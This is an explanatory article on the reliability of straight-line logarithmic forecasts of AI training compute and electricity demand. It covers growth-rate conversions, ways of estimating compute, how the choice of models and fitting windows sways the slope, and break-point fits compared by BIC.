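# How reliable are straight-line extrapolations of AI training compute and power demand?

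## What a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes

To predict how large artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become and how much electricity they will need, forecasters often plot figures for past systems against their dates on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line through the points and extend it into the future. Many of these lines come from Epoch AI, a research group whose overview page *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950. Utilities that plan power grids and governments that write AI law both use such forecasts.

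Before anyone can use an AI model, its developer trains it by running a very large number of small calculations over a very large amount of data. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts a recent training run for a leading language model at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, the job would take about 400 million years.

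A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, means the number of operations a chip performs each second. Training compute is that rate multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Developers mostly don't publish such figures, so outsiders estimate them, often from the hardware and the running time.

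### Why the scale is logarithmic

Training compute varies too widely between models to show clearly on an ordinary chart. Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010 starts with a small vision network from the University of Montreal, at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. On an ordinary chart one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top edge, OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be 4 centimetres above the axis. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would be 0.6 millimetres above it, and earlier models would be too close to the axis to tell apart from it.

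A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios. The distance from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is the same as the distance from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and each of these tenfold steps is one order of magnitude. A straight line on such a chart has the equation

log₁₀ C(t) = a + bt

where C(t) is training compute at time t, counted in years from some starting date, a is the height of the line at that date, and b is its slope. Undoing the logarithm gives

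C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, with C₀ = 10ᵃ and g = 10ᵇ.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute (a log-linear fit) means assuming that compute is multiplied by the same growth factor, g, every year, however large the runs have already become.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that training compute grows by the same factor every year. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because the amount of compute added must also grow every year. At a growth factor of 5, written 5x a year, training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are followed a year later by runs of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase of 4 × 10²⁵. From 10²⁷ FLOP, the same factor requires an increase of 4 × 10²⁷, so developers have to add a hundred times as many operations in the same twelve months. The equation for the line has no term for money, chips or electricity, and it sets no upper limit on compute.

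### Converting between the units

Writers quote the slope of the line in three ways, and the same trend can sound quite different in each. The first is the annual growth factor, g. The second is the number of orders of magnitude a year, b, which equals log₁₀ g. The third is the doubling time, which is log₁₀ 2 divided by b, or 0.301/b years.

If compute grows 5x a year, its line on a logarithmic chart has a slope of log₁₀ 5 = 0.699 orders of magnitude a year. Compute then doubles every (log₁₀ 2)/0.699 = 0.431 years, or 5.2 months, and grows tenfold every 1/0.699 = 1.43 years, or a little over 17 months.

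Doubling times tend to make differences in growth look small. A doubling time of 5.2 months corresponds to an annual growth factor of 5, and one of 6 months to a factor of 4. After four years, the faster trend has multiplied compute by 625 and the slower one by 256.

### The current rates, and four quantities that people confuse

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to the 5 November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A frontier run is a training run that ranks among the five largest by compute at its release. Epoch AI also reports that compute in this group has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. This is consistent with the annual rate, since a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at 5x a year. For notable models of every size since 2010, Epoch AI finds slightly slower growth of 4.4x a year, most of it from higher spending.

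The headline growth rate for electricity is lower. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, found that the power draw of the largest training runs (the top 5) grew 2.2x a year between 2018 and 2025. For the top 10, over fifteen years, the rate was 2.1x a year.

These two rates measure different things, and neither measures the total electricity use of data centres. It helps to distinguish four quantities.

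The compute of a training run is the total number of operations it performs, regardless of how long the run takes or how much power it draws. A developer can reach the same total with a large cluster in a month or a small one in a year.

The power draw of a training run is the peak electrical power it needs, including cooling and other overhead, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). According to estimates in the EPRI white paper, GPT-4 trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW, while the data centre used for Grok 3 and Grok 4 had a peak capacity of around 150 MW. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute rose about twentyfold but power draw rose only about sevenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt and runs have become longer.

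A site differs from a training run, which may occupy part of one data centre or spread over several, as Google's Gemini runs did. The largest known AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record computing capacity for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site's power capacity, measured in megawatts, grows more slowly because chips improve.

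Electricity demand is energy used over a period, measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The usual totals cover all data centres, including those used for video, cloud storage and other non-AI work. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives 447 TWh for 2025 and an expected 565 TWh for 2026. The International Energy Agency projects roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030 under current policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Even a record training run that drew 150 MW continuously for 100 days would use 0.36 TWh, less than a thousandth of demand in 2025.

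Putting the four growth rates into the same units shows how far apart they are.

| Quantity | Growth factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Increase over four years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of one frontier run (top 5 language models, since 2020) | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 625-fold |
| Computing capacity of the largest site (since August 2024) | 3.3x | 7 months | 0.52 | 116-fold |
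| Power draw of one frontier run (top 5, 2018 to 2025) | 2.2x | 10.5 months | 0.34 | 23-fold |
| Electricity demand of all data centres (2025 to 2026) | 1.26x | 3 years | 0.10 | 2.6-fold |

Forecasts for 2030 are easy to misread for the same reason, since some cover a single machine and others cover the whole industry. Epoch AI's summary of the white paper gives a projection of 4 to 16 GW for the largest single training run, and more than 100 GW as a plausible figure for all AI computing worldwide. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes another extrapolation, which puts the leading AI supercomputer at 9 GW in June 2030.

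### Who uses the forecasts

Grid planners need to know how large a single customer can become. When xAI built its first Memphis cluster, the site drew 5% of the local utility's peak power, and the EPRI white paper warns that individual training runs may come to rival the output of major power plants. Planners have little time to prepare, since Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

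Planners can project national totals without a fitted line. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) builds its scenarios state by state from sites that are operating, under construction or announced. It projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. For Virginia, the projected share in 2030 is 39% to 57%. These projections also change quickly. The new ones are about 60% higher than those EPRI made in 2024, according to Blanford in *Powering Intelligence*.

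Errors in such forecasts can affect electricity bills. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky notes that some industry observers blame flawed forecasts by the regional grid operator more than any actual rise in load. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts when it sets prices.

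Regulators use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize. The reasoning, which Heim and Koessler set out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and more capable models carry more risk. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

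On a logarithmic chart, a threshold is a horizontal line, and the slope of the trend determines how soon models cross it. At 5x a year, the frontier takes about 17 months to go from the European threshold to the American one. Many smaller developers follow later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler expected that regulators would have to update their thresholds for reasons like this.

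The same arithmetic underlies a current argument in the United States. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treated 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for regulation when it backed California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection, also a forecast, that a federal bill with the lower threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI, so the hardware cost of reaching any fixed threshold halves roughly every 1.7 years.

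Regulators cannot predict capability from a compute forecast, and even an accurate top-5 trend can miss advanced models trained with less compute. When lawmakers drafted the EU act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, made up 90% to 99% of training compute and tracked capability fairly well. Epoch AI argues that newer training methods have weakened that link. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

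Policy analysts sometimes extend the line much further into the future than utilities do. A report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, projects training compute to around 2040, with a separate curve that accounts for cost and hardware limits.

### The dispute over the method

Defenders of the straight line regard it as the best baseline available. Sevilla and Roldán, writing for Epoch AI in May 2024, found growth of 4x to 5x a year in several subsets of the data, and recommended starting from that range before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The trend had also continued through major changes in the field, including the move from image recognition to language models. Critics reply that a single slope hides the causes of growth, which include more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, which cannot keep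 lengthening indefinitely. Critics also think that the usual error margins are too narrow. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for frontier language models, which over four years ranges from a 256-fold increase to a 1,296-fold one. That interval leaves out the chance that the growth factor will change. It has changed before. In 2023 Lohn found that growth at the frontier had slowed after about 2017, and Sevilla and Roldán found a similar slowdown. Critics rely heavily on caveats that the forecasters published themselves. The EPRI white paper extends the 4x trend to 2030, but describes doing so as "a simplification that sets aside this uncertainty" and states that growth is almost certain to slow by the 2030s.

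## Choosing and measuring the data points

To fit a line, a forecaster needs a list of training runs with the date and number of FLOP for each. The dates are mostly easy to find because companies announce their models, but outsiders usually have to estimate the FLOP. The choice of which models to include can change the slope as much as the estimates do.

### Two ways of estimating a run's compute

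When a developer has not published the figure, Epoch AI works it out either from the size of the model or from the machines that trained it. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) sets out both formulas. The one based on the model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent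 models use only a fraction of them at a time, and for those N should include only the active ones.

The formula based on the machines is

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where peak speed is in FLOP/s and time is in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually sustain. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of the run waiting for memory and for each other.

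Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta gave its utilisation as 38% to 43%. Taking 40%:

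(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second answer is 16% higher, possibly because the chip-hours include work that the first formula leaves out. A 16% gap is barely visible on a logarithmic chart.

Few frontier runs are this well documented. Suppose outsiders know how many H100s a laboratory used, but know only that the run lasted 80 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation. They also don't know whether the laboratory used 16-bit numbers or 8-bit ones, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Their highest estimate of the training compute is then five times their lowest, even though they know the number of chips.

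These gaps are common. Epoch AI studied the 63 models since 2018 that ranked in the top 10 by compute at their release, and had utilisation figures for only 22. Where it did not know the number format, it assumed the most likely one, which is 16-bit for recent chips. That assumption may matter more in future, because Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong.

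Epoch AI's documentation for its database gives a 90% range for each estimate. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of estimates marked "confident", a factor of 10 of those marked "likely", and a factor of about 30 of those marked "speculative". Even a "confident" estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP has a ninefold range, from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. At 5x a year, frontier training compute takes about 16 months to grow ninefold.

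### Which runs to include

The narrowest choice is to plot only the training runs that set a record. This series is the most relevant to the size of the largest power connection, but it has few points, so one unusual system can distort the trend line, as two of Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs did in the 2010s. Most forecasters prefer a running top 5 or top 10, which includes every model that ranked that high when it was released, even if larger ones later overtook it.

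A wider series includes all notable models. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it appears in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, sets a record on a well-known benchmark, is historically important or reaches many users. Forecasters can also restrict any of these series to language models or to one company.

In its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line to several of these series.

| Series | Fitting window | Growth factor | Confidence interval | Increase over four years at this rate |
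|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 283-fold |
| Top 10, all kinds of model | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 789-fold |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 8,100-fold |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 625-fold |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x | 789-fold |

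The series cover different periods, so the table does not isolate the effect of the choice of series. The high growth rate for language models is still a poor guide to the future. Language models started out far smaller than the largest AI systems of the time and caught up with them around 2020. A line through all language models since 2017 includes that catch-up, which cannot happen again. The line for OpenAI's main GPT models is even steeper, at 10.9x a year, but it is fitted to only five models and the interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

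The number of models counted as "top" is arbitrary, and the choice could affect the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI repeated its fit for the top N models, with N from 1 to 20, and concluded that the growth factor was fairly stable. The results it published, for N from 5 to 20, range from 5.15x a year (for the top 11) to 5.44x (for the top 17). After four years, the higher rate gives a total about a quarter larger than the lower one. For models since 2018, Epoch AI also found no significant difference between the top 5, top 10 and top 15.

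This is good evidence that the choice between a top 5 and a top 10 matters little. It is weaker evidence about using only the record holder, because the printed results start at N = 5. The sixteen fits are also far from independent. Every longer list contains the same top five models with the same compute estimates, so errors in those estimates would affect all sixteen slopes.

Changing the rule for selecting models affects the estimated growth rate much more than changing N. In its 2022 paper, Epoch AI counted a model as large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. Epoch AI applied this older rule to the 2024 data and got growth of 3.7x a year, against 5.3x for the top 10. Over four years, compute would grow 187-fold at the lower rate and 789-fold at the higher one. Epoch AI prefers the top 10 because outliers and low-compute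 models affect it less. That is reasonable, but Epoch AI made the change after seeing the data under both definitions.

Ranking models by estimated compute also favours overestimates, because a model is more likely to make the top 5 if its compute is overestimated than if it is underestimated. If estimates have become less certain over time, this bias has grown and the line will be too steep.

### What the public data leave out

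The most recent data points are often the least certain because laboratories disclose so little. They also affect the slope the most because they are at the end of the line.

Finding the training runs is difficult. To compile its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of companies that had enough hardware to train one, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. To catch lesser-known developers, it searched benchmark results for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models already known to exceed the threshold. This search works as long as high scores indicate high compute. It will flag small runs that produced good results, and it may miss large runs that went badly.

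Smaller models are also increasingly under-represented. Epoch AI notes, in its projections of how many models will exceed various thresholds, that models well behind the frontier are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. This has little effect on a series of the top 5 models, but in a series of all notable models it removes recent points from the bottom of the chart and makes growth look faster than it was.

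Other models can be used only inside the company that built them, so a database of released models will include them months late or never. 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic published charts in December 2026 that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly released Claude model. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier, also with an unreleased model from November.

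The charts show pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, but also when it finds better data or a better method. Without knowing how much each contributed, outsiders cannot calculate the number of FLOP from a loss figure, so the charts do not fill the gap in the compute data.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

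Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The statement appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the article that accompanied Anthropic's charts. McCandlish, the company's chief architect, gave the same figure on X that day and added that it was far lower in many cases, according to 机器之心. In reply to a question, McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks such as coding, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

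This was bad news for the people who make the estimates. Nesov, replying in the same thread, had previously guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

After the disclosure Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

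6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The compute estimate fell by a factor of four, though neither change was very large on its own. When the token count depends on the parameter count, any error in the parameter count enters the formula twice. Anthropic has not published either count, so the new estimate may be no more accurate than the old one, but it now falls below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Forecasters should be careful about drawing conclusions from this statement. Anthropic did not give figures for individual models, and "most" allows for several that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may be among them, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. A trend in the largest runs depends on the models above that level. The statement also does not cover runs at OpenAI, Google or xAI.

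A training run below 10²⁶ FLOP would probably not make the top 5 in 2026, since it would use less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which came out in 2025. If a database had wrongly placed such a model in the top 5, a correction would replace it with the next-largest model. The effect on the slope would depend on the size of the replacement.

The disclosure is a reason to trust the data less. Outsiders overestimated the training compute of a group of recent models from a leading developer, and most of the individual estimates were too high. There is no particular reason to think their estimates for other secretive companies are better. But the disclosure doesn't refute the trend, because someone can accept everything Kaplan and McCandlish wrote and still believe that the largest runs are growing 5x a year.

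Anthropic still uses a lot of compute. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing 4x a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so a company's total spending can rise quickly while its individual training runs stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who uses company spending to fill in a missing training run is therefore plotting a different quantity.

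### When the best model is no longer the largest

Forecasters could once assume that a company's newest and best model was also its largest training run. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. It was better than GPT-4.5, released that February, but Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute to train.

GPT-4.5 had a very large first stage of training. By the time it came out, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning with relatively little compute. For a given budget, OpenAI could get more by applying reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by enlarging the first stage again. Applying it at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have needed more time and more training tasks, while competitors were releasing new models every few months. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users.

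GPT-5's effect on a chart depends on the series. It is missing from a series of record holders because it set no record. In a series of all notable models, it is one more point, and low for its date. In a series of OpenAI's flagship models, it turns the line downwards. None of these charts is wrong, but the record series is not a history of the best models, since it leaves out one of the most widely used models of 2025.

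Leaving out GPT-5 does not distort estimates of the largest run's power draw. The omission matters more to regulators who use compute as a guide to capability, and to anyone who assumes that companies must keep increasing the size of their runs to stay competitive. Epoch AI saw GPT-5 as a temporary exception and expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, which it did according to the available estimate.

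### Where the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Six weeks later, *The New York Times* published an interactive article by Aatish Bhatia on the arithmetic that data centres perform, which gave an estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training Astra. That is about twice the estimate for Grok 4 and would make Astra's training run the largest on public record.

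Info Data traces the number to estimates by Epoch AI, not to OpenAI. So does Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that used the newspaper's figures. A forecaster who finds the number in the *Times* and a matching one in Epoch AI's database therefore has one estimate made outside OpenAI, not two independent ones.

If the margin is a factor of 3, Astra's true compute could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the lower end, Astra would be smaller than the central estimate for Grok 4 and would not hold the record. Yet Astra is the last point on the chart, and newspaper readers cannot see that its figure is less certain than the one for GPT-3.

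The article also reported that training Astra took more than 50 million times as many operations as training GPT-1 did in 2018. Over eight years, that is growth of a little over 9x a year, well above the usual 5x. GPT-1 was small even for its time, so the comparison includes the years in which language models were catching up with other kinds of AI.

### How far a threefold error moves the slope

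Suppose there is one training run a year from 2020 to 2026, each exactly five times as large as the last. A log-linear fit then gives a growth factor of 5 per year.

Now suppose that the true compute of some runs was a third of the estimate. On the logarithmic scale, each of those points moves down by log₁₀ 3 = 0.477. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope then falls by

0.477 × Σ(t − t̄) / 28

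where t̄ is the middle year, 2023. The sum runs over the years whose points moved, and 28 is the sum of the squared distances of all seven years from 2023. Lowering the points for 2024, 2025 and 2026 gives distances of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The slope falls by 0.477 × 6/28 = 0.102, from 0.699 to 0.597 orders of magnitude a year. The growth factor falls from 5 to 10^0.597, or just under 4.

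| Runs with a third of the estimated compute | Fitted growth factor | Factor by which the 2030 forecast falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0x | 1 |
| 2023 only | 5.0x | 1.2 |
| 2026 only | 4.4x | 2.7 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 4.1x | 5.4 |
| 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 4.0x | 8.3 |
| All seven | 5.0x | 3 |

An error in the middle of the series does not change the slope, but the same error in the last point lowers the growth factor by more than 0.5. If three recent points are wrong, the forecast for 2030 falls more than eightfold, because the lower slope applies to every year of the extrapolation. Estimates that have become less accurate over time can distort the slope, but if outsiders have overestimated every run since 2020 by the same factor, the growth rate is still right and the forecast is too high by that factor.

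Overestimating recent runs also steepens a line through real data. A line through Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra rises 3.8x a year. If Grok 4 and Astra each used a third of the compute Epoch estimates, the line rises 3.1x a year. Five hand-picked points are too few for a serious forecast, but a larger dataset would have the same problem if its recent estimates were too high for the same reason. Anthropic's statement shows that this can happen, but not whether it has happened with the largest runs.

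## Choosing the start and end dates

Forecasters have to decide which years of training runs to fit. A window that reaches back to 2010 contains plenty of models, but some of the growth in it came from conditions that have since ended. A window that starts in 2020 is closer to current conditions, but it has so few models that one bad estimate can change the estimated growth rate. In the data Epoch AI analysed in May 2024, changing only the dates moves the growth factor for the ten largest runs from 6.9x a year to 4.2x.

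### Why the first and last points matter most

An ordinary least-squares fit picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the release date of model i, yᵢ is the logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models.

The formula is easier to understand with a line drawn from the centre of the data to each point. The slope of that line is sᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ)/(tᵢ − t̄), and the fitted slope becomes

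b = Σ wᵢsᵢ, with wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)².

The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines from the data's mean point to each model, and each model's weight grows with the square of its distance from the mean date. A model released four years from the mean date gets sixteen times the weight of one released one year from it.

The five-model line from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, which rises 3.8x a year, has a mean date of December 2023.

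| Model | Release | Years from the mean date | Share of the weight | Growth factor without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | −3.5 | 54% | 3.2x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | −0.7 | 2% | 3.8x |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 0.0 | under 1% | 3.8x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | +1.6 | 11% | 3.7x |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | +2.7 | 32% | 4.3x |

GPT-3 and Astra together account for 87% of the weight in determining the slope. Gemini Ultra was released almost exactly on the mean date, so dropping it barely changes the slope. Ending the line at Grok 4 gives compute growth of 4.3x a year, while starting it at GPT-4 gives 3.2x. After four years, the faster rate gives about three times as much compute as the slower one.

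A longer list of models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With fifteen evenly spaced points, the first and last still carry 35% of the weight.

### One dataset, several answers

Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis is useful here because it fitted the same series over different periods.

| Series | Fitting window | Growth factor | Increase over four years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10, all kinds of model | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x | 2,270-fold |
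| Top 10, all kinds of model | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 789-fold |
| Top 10, all kinds of model | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 311-fold |
| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x | 105-fold |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 283-fold |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 375-fold |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 8,100-fold |
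| Top 10 language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 10.0x | 9,800-fold |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 625-fold |

Moving the end date from 2020 to 2024 lowered the estimated growth rate for the top 10 and raised it for notable models. In June 2020, a forecaster using this database could have defended a rate of either 3.2x or 6.9x a year, depending on the series. After four years, projections at those two rates would differ by a factor of more than 20.

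Small changes to the start date often make little difference to the estimated growth rate. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) started the modern period in 2010 because researchers were already training large neural networks on graphics chips by then. They also considered 2012, the year of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that many people credit with starting the deep learning boom. Compute doubled every 5.6 months with the earlier start and every 5.7 months with the later one. Only seven of the 98 models fell between the two dates. Epoch AI found that the compute of the top 10 models since 2018 grew 4.2x a year, and got much the same result when it started in 2017 or 2019.

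The start date matters much more when the window includes a real change in the trend. Before 2010, training compute doubled only about every 21 months, so a line that started in the 1950s would badly underestimate recent growth. For language models, a line that starts in 2017 would overestimate it, because it includes the years when they were catching up. Moving the start to mid-2020 halves the growth factor for the top 10 language models.

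When a window spans a change in the trend, the fitted rate may not fall between the rates on either side. Sevilla and colleagues found this for the models that their older rule classed as large-scale. Compute in this group doubled every 3.0 months from September 2015 to December 2017, or 16x a year, and every 8.7 months from then until February 2022, or 2.6x a year. A single line through both periods gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, or 2.2x a year, which is slower than either. The line for the earlier period ended at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while the line for the later one started at about 10²² FLOP, thirty times lower. The single line is flatter because it has to fit that drop as well as the growth on each side.

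End dates get less attention because most forecasters stop at the present, which can be an unusual moment. Each of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP in its first stage of training to continue that pattern. GPT-5 was much smaller, so a forecaster who updated the chart when it came out would have concluded that OpenAI's trend had broken. Thirteen months later GPT-6 Astra came close to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same forecaster might have concluded that the trend was only delayed.

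### One line or two

Instead of choosing a start date by eye, forecasters can fit a line that is allowed to bend, and use the data to estimate when it bends. The date of the change is called a break point. The simplest version has a kink:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the break point τ and b + c after it, so a negative c means that growth has slowed. The two segments meet at τ. A more flexible version also lets the line jump up or down at τ, which it would need to do to fit the drop after 2017.

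A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, since setting c to zero gives the straight line back. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that growth changed. Forecasters need a way to tell whether the improvement is worth the extra complexity, and a common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a least-squares fit it is, apart from a constant,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

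where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line, and k is the number of parameters that the forecaster had to estimate. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with every added parameter. The version with the lowest total wins.

Suppose there are 100 models. A kink adds two parameters, the change in slope and its date, so it raises the second term by 2 ln 100 = 9.2. To make up for this, the kink must reduce the RSS by about 9%. With only 20 models, it must reduce the RSS by about 26%.

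Epoch AI calculated the BIC for each series. The values are comparable only within a row.

| Series | BIC, one line | BIC, kink | BIC, jump | Growth after a kink | Growth after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,361.3 | 5.6x | 4.6x |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo programs | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 4.2x | 4.8x |
| Top 10, with them | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 3.3x | 4.4x |
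| All notable language models | 682.7 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 6.5x | 71x |
| Top 10 language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 5.0x | 6.7x |

For the top 10 without the AlphaGo programs, adding a kink to the straight line lowers the BIC by 21. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the kink are about 35,000 to 1, using the standard approximation of e raised to half the difference in BIC. Epoch AI also refitted the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and the kinked line beat the straight one in all of them.

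For all notable models, the straight line has the lowest BIC, but the margin is not secure, since a kinked line had the lowest BIC in 42% of the resamples. There is no good evidence of a change in the trend since 2010, but the data don't rule one out.

If the line for language models can jump in November 2022, the best fit has compute growing 71x a year from then on. That slope is based on only a few models over 18 months, which shows why the BIC's penalty for extra parameters is necessary. The BIC correctly favours the straight line.

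Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a slowdown with a different selection of models. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and found that adding a kink to the trend line lowered the BIC by 32. On Lohn's scale, a drop of 5 to 10 is already strong evidence.

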